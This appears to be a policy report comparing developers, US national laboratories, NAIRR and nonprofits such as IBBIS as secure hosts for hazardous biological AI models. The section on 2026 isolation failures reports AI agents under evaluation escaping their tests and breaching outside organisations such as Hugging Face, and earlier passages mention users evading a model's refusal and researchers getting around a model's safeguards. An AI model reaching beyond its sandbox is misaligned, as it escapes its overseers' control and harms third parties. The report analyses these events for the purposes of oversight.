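Some evidence supports the claim about monitoring. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes five cases between late 2025 and mid-2026 in which Anthropic found researchers using its models for potentially dangerous biology. In one, automated classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application. The model refused, and the user turned to less restricted models through connections that hid the user's location. Anthropic blocked the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

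A developer can see such a pattern because it watches several models and many customers at once. A host running a single enclave would have seen at most the refusal. But the five cases are the ones Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed. Some of the users were scientists with real institutional posts, who might have passed an ordinary identity check. Anthropic stressed how hard it is to judge intent in this field. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes its cautious claim that the scientists used the models in ways that "could support" weapons development.

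A developer can cut off an account almost at once, but working out which legitimate questions to let through takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards so broad that they passed almost every biology question to a less capable model. It later cut these diversions by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Rewriting the rules its classifiers apply took several weeks, which is still faster than the months that NIH committees can take over a single request for genetic data.

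Governments can also override a developer. The United States placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers described ways around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. Anthropic then improved its classifier, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 went first to approved US organisations (HLTH, 2026). A laboratory that had built its work around either model could not get access through another host.

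### Specialised models and small developers

The case is weaker for models built only for biology. Google DeepMind runs AlphaFold3 on a public server but also gives the weights to non-commercial users, so it cannot see how they use them. EvolutionaryScale releases only the small, filtered version of ESM3, which is closer to what a biosecurity expert would choose.

Neither licence sorts users mainly by risk. Under AlphaFold3's terms, a company developing a vaccine cannot have the weights, while a university scientist can have them whatever she plans to do. These terms protect a commercial interest and incidentally limit the number of copies. A developer hosting a model for biosecurity reasons would need to assess the risk each user poses.

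A small academic developer cannot copy OpenAI's approach. It would need people to verify businesses and identity documents, lawyers to write enforceable terms, classifiers to scan queries, specialists to assess the alerts, and someone to act when a customer reports a breach. OpenAI spreads these costs over a large commercial business, which also lets it give away access under Rosalind Biodefense. A university group usually has a research grant that ends after a few years. Rivera's doubts about whether such groups can judge applicants apply even more to running these safeguards, because that work continues for as long as the model is worth misusing.

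OpenAI's monitoring would not transfer easily to protein models either, because a query to one reveals little about the user's intent. Even a large company would need new tools, and biologists to interpret the results.

The argument about copies can also favor transferring a small group's weights, if the new host is much more secure and the group deletes the original. Suppose the group's server had a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year and a professional host had a 1% chance. Moving the weights and deleting the original would cut the risk from 10% to 1%, while keeping both copies would raise it to 10.9%.

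### Isolation failures in 2026

Developers' claim to superior security was weakened in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which its AI agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a July evaluation of their hacking skills. Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some of them months earlier.

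The operators wrongly believed that these tests could not affect the outside world. A secure environment for biological AI depends on the same kind of isolation. Anthropic's delay in finding its failures is as worrying as the failures themselves, because a host cannot contain a leak it has not noticed.

The incidents provide much less evidence about theft of biological models. In each case a model got out of a test, whereas theft involves an intruder getting in and copying the weights. The failures also occurred in testing rather than in the services that vetted biologists use. A narrow model such as ESM3 predicts and designs proteins, and has no means of attacking a network.

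General models are different because the model itself can be a security risk. OpenAI gives both GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra the highest rating on its scale for cybersecurity risk, and it offers GPT-Rosalind-6 in tools that can run software. Anyone who put such a model in an enclave with pathogen data would have to contain the model as well as its users. A national laboratory or a nonprofit would face the same problem, probably with fewer people who knew the model well. The failures therefore weaken the claim that developers are secure, but they don't prove that anyone else would do better.

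The companies first responded largely by pausing work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training over the summer. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside evaluations of hacking skills and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Pausing work does not show whether the isolation now holds, but those evaluators could test it.

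### What developers have not published

OpenAI has published how often its models refuse questions, but it does not appear to have published how many applicants it rejects, how long reviews take, how many people use each programme, or which countries they work in. The partners it names are mostly large companies and well-known institutions, so readers can infer little from them about how a small laboratory would fare. Anthropic has not published comparable figures for its verification programme either.

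Appeals are equally unclear. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites unsuccessful applicants to submit a revised proposal but warns that it cannot give them detailed feedback. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI tells applicants who have questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice or contact its support team. The rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits after a biosecurity assessment, make its decisions "final and binding". Because a company has an interest in admitting paying customers and avoiding scandal, an applicant might reasonably want someone outside the company to review a refusal, but neither company appears to offer this.

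## The case for government agencies and national laboratories

A public agency doesn't need to win paying customers, and an applicant it refuses can complain to legislators, who can question its officials in public, change the law it works under or cut its budget. US law does, however, limit when anyone can sue the government. Supporters of government hosting also argue that governments know more than companies about who might build a biological weapon, already decide who may handle dangerous pathogens, and own large, well-guarded computers.

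Government intelligence could expose applicants who would pass an ordinary identity check, as some of the scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed might have. An intelligence service may know that a laboratory works for a foreign military, even if the laboratory's website doesn't mention it. Access to classified information also helps a host judge a model's output. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) points out that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bioweapon are accurate, because much of the relevant information is classified. A government host could ask someone with the necessary clearance. But if it refused an applicant because of secret intelligence, it might be unable to explain why, which would make the refusal hard to challenge.

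Governments' experience with licensing applies less directly. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program registers laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, and the FBI vets the people who work with them. A host could borrow those procedures and some of the staff. However, Judd (2026) notes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that the programme governs physical possession of the agents and not access to their genetic sequences, many of which are public. A licence to hold a virus does not determine who may use a model trained on measurements of that virus. Many people who want to use the model will be computational biologists who have never needed such a licence.

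### Two laboratories that already restrict access

Two of the six case studies behind the NTI framework come from US national laboratories, which Carter and Butchello do not name. These two studies are the closest thing to direct evidence on how a government host would perform.

The first laboratory develops datasets, software and AI design systems for biodefence, often with universities and companies. Access to each resource depends on what it can do. The laboratory has published some of the datasets and tools in full. It plans to share its design systems, which include generative AI models, with vetted collaborators such as academic laboratories and biotechnology companies. The most sensitive systems connect generative models to experiments and feed the results back into the models. Outsiders must use these systems on site, under direct supervision. The funder generally decides who needs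 vetting, and the laboratory investigates them.

The second laboratory built a model of how an epidemic would spread through the United States. Its staff thought the model was riskier than published epidemic models because it uses fine-grained information about the country's geography and population. Only federal agencies can request scenarios, and the staff run the model themselves and explain the results in a series of briefings.

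Neither laboratory had much trouble with the work that worries small developers. The first reported no difficulty with computing costs, staff, licensing agreements or checks on collaborators. The second found its restrictions easy to set up, largely because its government sponsor had told it to keep the model closed. The group believes the choice would have been much harder without that instruction. Interviewees were confident that their laboratories could host even very large biological models.

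The first laboratory faced a strong expectation among biologists that researchers will share their tools. It also had no established method for deciding how risky a tool was, so it consulted biosecurity experts ad hoc, and it now wants a more systematic and transparent process. The second laboratory had trouble finding journals that would accept results from a closed model. Full runs of its model also need so much computing power that agencies are limited in how often they can use it.

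These accounts support the claim that national laboratories have the machines, lawyers and security staff to host hazardous biological AI. They are weaker evidence that the laboratories could run a public service. The first laboratory worked with collaborators it could investigate one at a time, and the second served agencies of its own government. A host might receive applications from hundreds of universities it had never dealt with. Both accounts also come from the laboratories' own staff, so they don't show how long outside users waited or whether the answers were useful.

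The second laboratory's method has one advantage over a TRE. Users receive only the answers to agreed questions, so they cannot probe the model or retrain it. Such briefings suit an agency planning for an epidemic, but a vaccine designer could not use them to test thousands of variants and adjust her method after each round.

### What the US Department of Energy could offer

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories. Some design nuclear weapons, while others do only unclassified science. In 2024 the DOE asked for advice on a planned programme to build scientific AI models with its classified and unclassified data. Hanke and colleagues responded on behalf of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and their advice can be read as a set of conditions for a government host.

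The proposal would keep most biological data open and restrict only data that meets two tests. The data must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or could be modified to cause one. It must also reveal something useful to an attacker, such as how the pathogen spreads, how it evades immunity, or how a DNA order could escape screening. Data on how a harmless bacterial virus spreads would therefore stay open. For the restricted data, DOE would provide strong cybersecurity and a clear application process for researchers with a legitimate need for the data.

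The proposed conditions for models are stricter. DOE would not let anyone use its resources to build a model likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risks. Staff would develop an approved model inside secured government facilities, with protection against insider threats, and would not publish its weights. A university or company that received a copy would need similar security, which NTI's framework does not require.

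The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for secure computing environments at DOE and the National Science Foundation, where researchers could use restricted federal data. It also backed the National AI Research Resource, a separate programme for sharing computing. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes that another agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identify the biological datasets that could enable a pandemic. The agency would then make managed access a condition of federal research money or computing time. This would give the government leverage over academic developers without a new licensing law, but it would not reach companies that needed neither federal money nor federal computing time.

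Judd has the most developed design. Congress would pay for a pilot run by several national laboratories under a lead laboratory, and researchers would analyse sensitive data in a TRE without moving it. He suggests Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as the lead because it has both a major genome institute and a supercomputing centre. He cites as a precedent All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health study of health with more than 750,000 participants. Researchers can see its summary data after accepting the terms online. To reach individual records, they need a verified institution, ethics training and a signed agreement, and must work in a cloud system that blocks data downloads.

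All of Us shows that a US agency can run a secure environment for outside users, which neither laboratory case study shows. But its main risk is exposing participants' identities, so it has not tested whether government staff can recognise a hazardous sequence. Judd's pilot would also depend on agencies volunteering their data, and he noted in May 2026 that Congress had not passed a law to create the national data network on which he based the pilot.

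### The Genesis Mission after one year

DOE's largest AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the energy secretary to connect supercomputers, secure cloud systems, scientific AI models, federal datasets and robotic laboratories in one platform. Biotechnology is one of the order's six priority fields.

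Several of the order's provisions would suit a secure environment. The secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, set uniform access rules for outsiders, and apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers DOE well placed for this work because of its laboratories and experience with large scientific facilities. But the order does not mention pathogens or biosecurity, so DOE could comply with it without writing special rules for the most hazardous data.

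| Host's task | What the order calls for | What was public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provide computing | Supercomputers and secure cloud systems, with a first demonstration by 21 August 2026 | The American Science Cloud, a platform shared by the laboratories |
| Admit outsiders | Strict vetting and standard agreements | Access for approved teams from the first funding round |
| Protect sensitive data | Compliance with classification, privacy and export rules | No apparent scheme for hazardous pathogen data |
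| Account for its work | A yearly report to the president | Project totals and funding, but apparently no figures on refusals or security incidents |

The American Science Cloud is the part of Genesis that most resembles a host. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, only teams from the first funding round could use it in September, and they also needed approval to use its model gateway. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads Genesis, said in November that the programme had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, a success rate below 6%. Such a competition mainly rewards promising research and does not replace an access committee. A virologist with a good reason to use a hazardous model but no Genesis award would have had no evident way to get access.

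The cloud is also unfinished. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* describes scientists using early prototypes and lists what the platform will do once deployed. It is meant to replace the dozens of login systems that DOE's laboratories and research facilities use, according to ESnet, the department's scientific network. A common login would also improve security, because a host could notice a user who spread suspicious requests across several laboratories.

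It is less clear where hazardous data would go. ESnet describes the cloud as the foundation for open science within Genesis, while the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* says that the wider platform will span open and classified systems. A classified system would guard pathogen data well, but most academic biologists have no security clearance. They would need an intermediate system with strict checks but no clearance requirement, and the department does not appear to have announced one for biology.

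The need may not be urgent yet, because the biology that PNNL, a DOE laboratory in Washington State, describes as part of Genesis involves automated experiments and microbes that help make fuels and chemicals. But the same automation could quickly produce hazardous data if someone used it to study a dangerous virus. Hopkins warns that automated laboratories could run thousands of experiments and generate large datasets on how pathogens spread or evade immunity. DOE would do well to write its rules for such data before a project it funds produces any.

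Genesis also weakens the argument from accountability. The energy secretary reports on it to the president each year, and Congress has to ask for information separately. The order requires the report to cover users, partnerships and scientific results, but not rejected applications, misuse or breaches. Congress could require reporting on those too by passing a law like the one Judd proposes.

### Britain and the European Union

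Britain has several of the parts a public host would need. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including in biology. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer for AI research. The new AI Biosecurity Lab brings money and promises of access from developers. The institute could judge how dangerous a model was while a university centre ran the computers, to keep the two jobs separate. The government does not appear to have announced such an arrangement.

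The European Union is further from having a host. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes biosecurity rules for products that could be misused, such as synthetic DNA. Rules on sales could stop an attacker from turning a design into a virus, but they would not create a place to run a hazardous model. The EU also helps fund a network of public supercomputers, but an operator would have to add staff to vet applicants and inspect results before its machine could hold such a model.

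### Would government hosting keep too much secret?

Government laboratories are used to keeping secrets, and critics fear that this secrecy would harm science. The closed epidemic model is a mild example, because its results may be excellent but few people outside the group can check them.

Researchers can still publish when access to data is controlled. UK Biobank, a British charity with public funding, holds genetic and health records from 500,000 people and requires researchers to apply to use them. Judd credits it with more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers. Publishing would be harder for a biosecurity host, though. A paper based on health records can usually report an average without revealing anyone's personal data, whereas a finding about which mutations help a virus spread may itself be hazardous.

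The same problem affects what a host can tell the public about its own models. Hanke and colleagues warn that safety tests could produce a guide to misuse, and that even stating that a model can make a virus more transmissible might attract attackers. They want DOE to keep such details private. A government host would then have a good reason to withhold the evidence that voters and scientists need to judge its work. Legislators could hear it in closed session, as they do with intelligence, but independent biologists could attend only if someone cleared them.

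### What happens when political priorities change?

A secure environment has to last as long as its contents are dangerous, which may be much longer than one administration. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included secure facilities for testing models, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. Hopkins notes that Trump's AI Action Plan then included a similar provision, but a host that had hired staff under Biden's order could not have counted on that.

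Officials can shift funding even when policy stays the same. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis. If the reports are right, Genesis benefits now, but a later official could use the same discretion to take money away from it. Most national laboratories have some protection because universities or companies run them under long contracts, so their staff usually stay when the president changes. A law with its own funding would protect a host better than an executive order, though Congress could repeal it.

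Some scientists may not want to give their names because they fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation, according to one expert whom Carter and Butchello interviewed. A government host would hold users' names, projects and queries, and a future administration would inherit those files. A legislature could forbid officials to use the records for anything except security and require an outside body to keep the link between names and queries, but worried applicants would still have to trust the government to follow those rules.

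### When defensive work looks offensive

Foreign governments may suspect that a state is using its secure environment to prepare weapons. This suspicion is hard to dispel because whether the work is legal under the Biological Weapons Convention depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders cannot see. The convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types or in quantities that they cannot justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. A country may therefore study a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine.

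The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Inspectors visit declared sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but negotiators never agreed on an equivalent for biology, and talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Member states are supposed to submit yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, but nobody routinely checks them. The states drew up the declaration forms in the 1980s and early 1990s, long before models like Evo 2 existed.

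The suspicion has precedents. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a vast weapons programme in breach of it. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. US officials called both projects defensive, but some arms-control experts thought they went too far.

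AI models make intentions even harder to judge, because a vaccine developer and a weapons designer can ask them the same question. Inspectors could at least search a laboratory for fermenters, animal rooms or stocks of a pathogen, but with a model they would have only files and logs, which its host controls.

Genesis could attract this suspicion without doing anything improper. Its national challenges include designing weapons components and scaling up biological discovery, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department was on track to commit more than $200 million to the programme in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. These facts don't suggest that anyone is working on biological weapons, but a foreign analyst would see biology, weapons design, military money and classified computers in one programme,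 and could not inspect any of it.

A government can reduce the suspicion by choosing a laboratory like Lawrence Berkeley, which does unclassified research, over Lawrence Livermore or Los Alamos, which also design nuclear weapons. The host could publish a list of approved projects, leaving out hazardous details. It could also follow Hanke and colleagues' advice not to test a model's pandemic-level capabilities in a laboratory, and to use harmless stand-ins when a physical experiment is necessary. They proposed this for safety, but it would also keep the government from making the organisms that would alarm other countries most.

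Company hosting would not avoid the problem entirely, since Livermore already uses AI from OpenAI's biodefence programme. But a state host has more to prove, because the same government runs the environment, employs some of its users and commands an army. It could invite foreign scientists onto the access committee, but they would see some of the material the environment exists to protect and still could not rule out a second, classified project elsewhere.

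## The secure tier of the US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is another US public programme that could host hazardous biological AI. It connects researchers and teachers with computing, data and AI models that federal agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian science agency, leads NAIRR and launched it as a pilot in January 2024. One part, NAIRR Secure, is for work with sensitive data. So far that data has been mostly medical, and a system that protects medical records well could still let a dangerous virus design leak out.

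### From pilot to permanent programme

NAIRR began with a 2020 law that required the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House to study the idea. A task force of 12 experts recommended building it in phases. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI then gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, NSF said at the time. NSF kept the pilot running after President Trump revoked that order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NAIRR has therefore survived the kind of political change that could close a government host.

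The National AI Research Resource pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure, Government Executive (2026) reports. On 1 September NSF announced an operations centre to manage the change. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

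The centre will build a single website for requests, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users. It will not be a host, because the National Science Foundation's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which set the terms of the award, bars spending it on the computers that researchers use. If NAIRR offered an environment for pathogen data, a laboratory, university or company would have to run the machines with other funding. The award averages $7 million a year for coordination. NSF does not appear to publish a total budget for NAIRR, whose costs are spread across many agencies and donors.

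The terms also require the centre to set security requirements for users and suppliers, and these could include biosecurity rules. The centre has a year to propose how it will handle applications, and two years to complete any handover from the pilot's teams. But the programme description does not mention NAIRR Secure, so it is unclear who will run it in the long term.

Congress does not appear to have written NAIRR into law yet. A House committee voted 29 to 0 on 25 June to approve the CREATE AI Act, which would do so, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Senators had introduced their own version in April. The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year of passage and report publicly on its progress every year. The bill authorises no specific sum and gives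 NAIRR no biosecurity duties.

A vote may take some time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills in a broader AI package had reached the House floor. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the House version of the CREATE AI Act, said a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December. It is unclear whether that bill would cover NAIRR.

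### What NAIRR Secure protects

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) lead NAIRR Secure. Its purpose, according to the National Science Foundation, is to strengthen "secure, privacy-preserving AI research". NIH and DOE are exploring secure environments for controlled-access data, which researchers need permission to use. That wording suggests a series of trials more than a standing service.

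Most of the known contributions are medical:

- NIH offers biomedical datasets and access to its own computing and data platforms.
- Datavant, a health-data company, pledged $2.6 million, mainly in access to software that links a patient's records from different places without revealing who the patient is.
- Palantir offered its data platforms at NIH to help expand the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative, which grew out of the COVID-19 patient database that many researchers used during the pandemic.
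- Another partner promised large clinical datasets drawn from everyday health care.

In one project, Oak Ridge National Laboratory used NAIRR Secure resources to develop AI models that generate synthetic cancer reports. The aim was to work within HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

The agencies have said less about which computers NAIRR Secure uses. The Department of Energy's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* lists two computing resources for NAIRR as a whole: Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer and a collection of experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory. DOE extended Summit's life by only a year for this work, so a long-term host would need another machine.

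Oak Ridge has a suitable security system, called CITADEL. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) describes how researchers can use health records, and data covered by US arms-export rules, on Summit and its successor, Frontier. The inclusion of arms-export data is encouraging because those rules exist to keep information from hostile governments, not to protect privacy. However, neither Oak Ridge nor DOE appears to have confirmed that NAIRR Secure uses CITADEL.

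### How a researcher applies

NSF does not appear to have published a separate application procedure for NAIRR Secure, so the best guide is the general procedure for the NAIRR Pilot. For its first call, in 2024, the Pilot asked for a description of up to three pages and the team leader's CV. Applicants had to mention any health-privacy or export restrictions on their data. They also had to list the citizenship of everyone who needed an account, because some of the machines are at federal sites with restrictions.

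Staff from several of the participating sites reviewed the requests. They considered whether the project fitted the call's theme, whether its method was feasible, how much computing it needed, and whether the team had the right experience. Approved teams usually had six months to finish. A researcher who wanted controlled-access data would normally need separate permission from whoever controls it, such as an NIH committee.

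These rules would cause trouble for a virologist who wanted to train a model on measurements of how mutations help a virus evade immunity. The reviewers have no criterion for judging whether her project could help someone build a weapon. If they approved it, the pilot would post her name, institution, project title and abstract on its website, which would help a thief find her work. All her results would also have to be "open and publishable", although they might be the most dangerous part of the project.

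### NAIRR against the requirements for hazardous biology

The virologist's data would count as BDL-3 or above, and her model probably as NTI level 4. The table compares what the two frameworks would require of a host with what NAIRR and its partners have.

| Requirement | What exists | What could be added | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A CV for the team leader, a US affiliation, and citizenship details for some machines | Government identification, hardware keys, training in preventing misuse | No major gap |
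| Review of the project's hazard | Review of feasibility, experience and computing needs | Questions about pathogens on the application form | Biosecurity reviewers with the power to refuse |
| Isolation | Protected systems for sensitive data at Oak Ridge and San Diego, neither confirmed as part of NAIRR Secure | A separate area for pathogen data on one of these systems | Any announced NAIRR environment for such data |
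| Control of weights | NIH limits on sharing and keeping models trained on some human genetic data | A similar rule for models trained on pathogen data | Any announced technical barrier to copying the weights |
| Checks on what leaves | Rules that protect patients' identities | A second review by virologists | A definition of a hazardous result, and an exemption from the duty to publish |

Identity checks would be the easiest to improve, because a host could copy the steps already listed in NTI's framework. Isolation could be achieved by adapting existing systems. San Diego, which leads the operations centre, opened its own environment for NIH controlled-access data in June. *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026) describes it as meeting NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information on computers outside the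 government. San Diego therefore has recent experience of this kind of work, although its NAIRR award won't pay for such a system.

The NIH limits on models are the closest existing rule to what the BDL proposal calls for. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, reproduces an NIH notice about generative models trained on controlled-access genetic data. Approved users may share such a model, including its parameters, only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they may not keep it when the project ends. NIH already accepts, then, that a trained model can be as sensitive as its training data. But unlike a trusted research environment, such a rule depends on users being honest.

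Hazard review and output checks are harder to fix because both need people who can recognise a dangerous experiment. Neither NSF nor the operations centre appears to have hired such people for this purpose.

### Why protecting patients is a different problem

Unlike medical records, which are each sensitive on their own, measurements of virus mutations are most dangerous when combined. One leaked measurement may do little harm, but the full set could show someone how to make the virus spread more easily.

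Some of NAIRR Secure's main tools would therefore be of little use. Synthetic data is meant to keep the patterns in real records without describing any real patient. A synthetic version of the virus measurements would still be dangerous if it kept the dangerous pattern, and would be no good for vaccine research if it didn't. Software that hides identities while linking records would not help, because the virus measurements contain no patient identities.

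Output checks for privacy also differ from those for biological hazards. Under HIPAA, a hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, and then generally treat the remaining data as anonymous. No comparable checklist exists for findings about viruses. A privacy reviewer might approve a table of average effects for each mutation because it mentions no patients, even if it contained the information an attacker wanted.

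Basic security measures, namely encrypted storage, activity logs, isolated networks and signed agreements, protect both kinds of data. NAIRR Secure could provide these while someone else supplied the biological judgement.

### The case for using NAIRR

NAIRR already reaches scientists that a specialised host might overlook. A virologist at a small college can apply without winning a place in the Genesis Mission or working for a company that OpenAI has approved. Researchers and educators in all 50 states have used the pilot. Microsoft, one of its donors, encourages researchers from rural areas, minority-serving institutions, and states that receive little federal research money to apply for its NAIRR resources. The Senate bill would also require a free tier of access.

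NAIRR is more open about its users than the AI companies are. It publishes project titles and abstracts, so outsiders can see who gets resources and for what, though this practice would need changes for hazardous work. NSF also has staff to review requests, partners who supply computers, and an operations centre with five years of funding, all of which a new host would have to arrange before admitting users.

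### The case against

NAIRR serves people based in the United States, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi or London could not apply. The Senate bill would largely keep this rule. The bill would also exclude anyone who works for, or acts on behalf of, certain foreign governments, currently those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This exclusion might deter some state-backed theft, but it would not stop an American scientist who meant to cause harm.

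NAIRR also depends heavily on gifts. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other resources, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits (Albergotti, 2024, *Silicon Valley teams up with U.S. government to democratize access to AI*). Together these pledges exceed the operations centre's five-year award. Donors also choose what to give. Anthropic, for instance, offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. Such gifts may suit a six-month project, but hazardous data could remain dangerous long after cloud credits run out.

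The lack of a biosecurity mandate is a more serious problem, because the programme's rules favour openness. The Senate bill would have NAIRR's managers encourage users to make their software open-source. This is sensible for most publicly funded research, and "encourage" leaves room for exceptions, but a manager who restricted a pathogen model would be working against the programme's usual aims. The bill's research-security provisions would not fill the gap, because they refer to a 2021 presidential memorandum that mainly concerns foreign interference in research and do not require anyone to assess whether a project is dangerous.

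### Has anyone proposed it?

The main managed-access proposals do not name NAIRR as a host for hazardous biological AI, though a less prominent document may. Judd's plan for federal biological data, which would include pathogen datasets, comes closest, but it would give the work to DOE's national laboratories.

Two of Judd's ideas would still be useful to NAIRR. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to develop common labels for biological data, including one for biosecurity risk. NAIRR's website could use that label to send requests for hazardous data to a specialist committee. He also warns that someone could combine individually low-risk records to reconstruct sensitive characteristics of a pathogen. NAIRR is supposed to bring many datasets together, so it would need to consider this risk even if it never accepted data that was hazardous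 by itself.

NAIRR would be better suited to handling access to a secure environment than to hosting one. It could take applications and supply ordinary computing, while a national laboratory ran the secure system and a committee with biosecurity expertise decided whom to admit. NSF, NIH and DOE would first have to let that committee refuse projects that had passed scientific review, and exempt approved projects from the requirement to publish everything.

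## The case for nonprofits and academic consortia

A nonprofit host doesn't sell models or supply an army, so rival companies, foreign scientists and journals might trust it with material they would not give to one another. A company would hesitate to store its weights with a competitor. A virologist in a country that has poor relations with the United States might not want a US government laboratory to keep a record of her queries. One person Carter and Butchello interviewed for their case studies thought that platforms run by US organisations might not work for models meant for wide international use.

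Nonprofits and academic consortia (groups of universities that run a service together) can draw on researchers who know each other's work. A committee of virologists may already know an applicant's laboratory and can tell whether her project follows from her earlier work. A company's compliance team would have to judge this from documents.

One small foundation in the case studies, which collects datasets for training biological AI models, relies almost entirely on knowing its partners. A partner who wants access emails the foundation, sets up a username and password, and uses a key that the foundation assigns. The foundation has not felt the need for formal checks because it has mostly dealt with people it already knew.

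Familiarity is a reasonable guide for the foundation, which removes sequences matching known pathogens and toxins from its datasets, but a weaker one for hazardous material. Relying on it favours applicants from well-connected laboratories, and colleagues may be slow to suspect someone they have worked with for years. Some of the users Anthropic caught held real scientific posts.

### How IBBIS guards Microsoft's data

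The clearest working example of a nonprofit host involves data and software from a study of DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began a confidential study of weaknesses in those checks and spent ten months working with outside partners on tests and fixes. They published the study in *Science* in October 2025, once the fixes were in wide use.

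Some of the data and code could still have helped someone get past the checks, but other scientists needed them to test and extend the work. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that scientists could reproduce the results, while others urged restraint.

Microsoft placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which already knew the field of DNA synthesis screening. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science* describes IBBIS as an independent organisation based in Geneva that grew out of an NTI project. IBBIS launched in February 2024 as the long-term home of a shared tool for screening DNA orders. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America had guided the tool's design,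 according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024).

A researcher who wants the restricted material goes through four steps:

1. She tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. She signs an agreement tailored to her request, which includes non-disclosure terms.
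4. IBBIS gives her the material.

The data and code are divided into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the risk subsides. If IBBIS could no longer run the programme, a trusted organisation would take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the costs.

*Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for handling hazardous information. The endorsement matters because most scientific journals require authors to share their data and tools openly. A journal can refer readers who want to check a result to an outside custodian, even after the authors have changed jobs. The Microsoft-led group used IBBIS again in July 2026 for the restricted data from a follow-up study,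 *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

Judged by the Five Safes, this arrangement is still far from a trusted research environment (TRE).

| Control | What Microsoft describes | What a full TRE would add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Checks on identity and affiliation, and a signed agreement | A binding agreement with the user's institution |
| Safe projects | Expert review of the intended use | Little or nothing |
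| Safe data | Tiers based on hazard | Loading only what the project needs |
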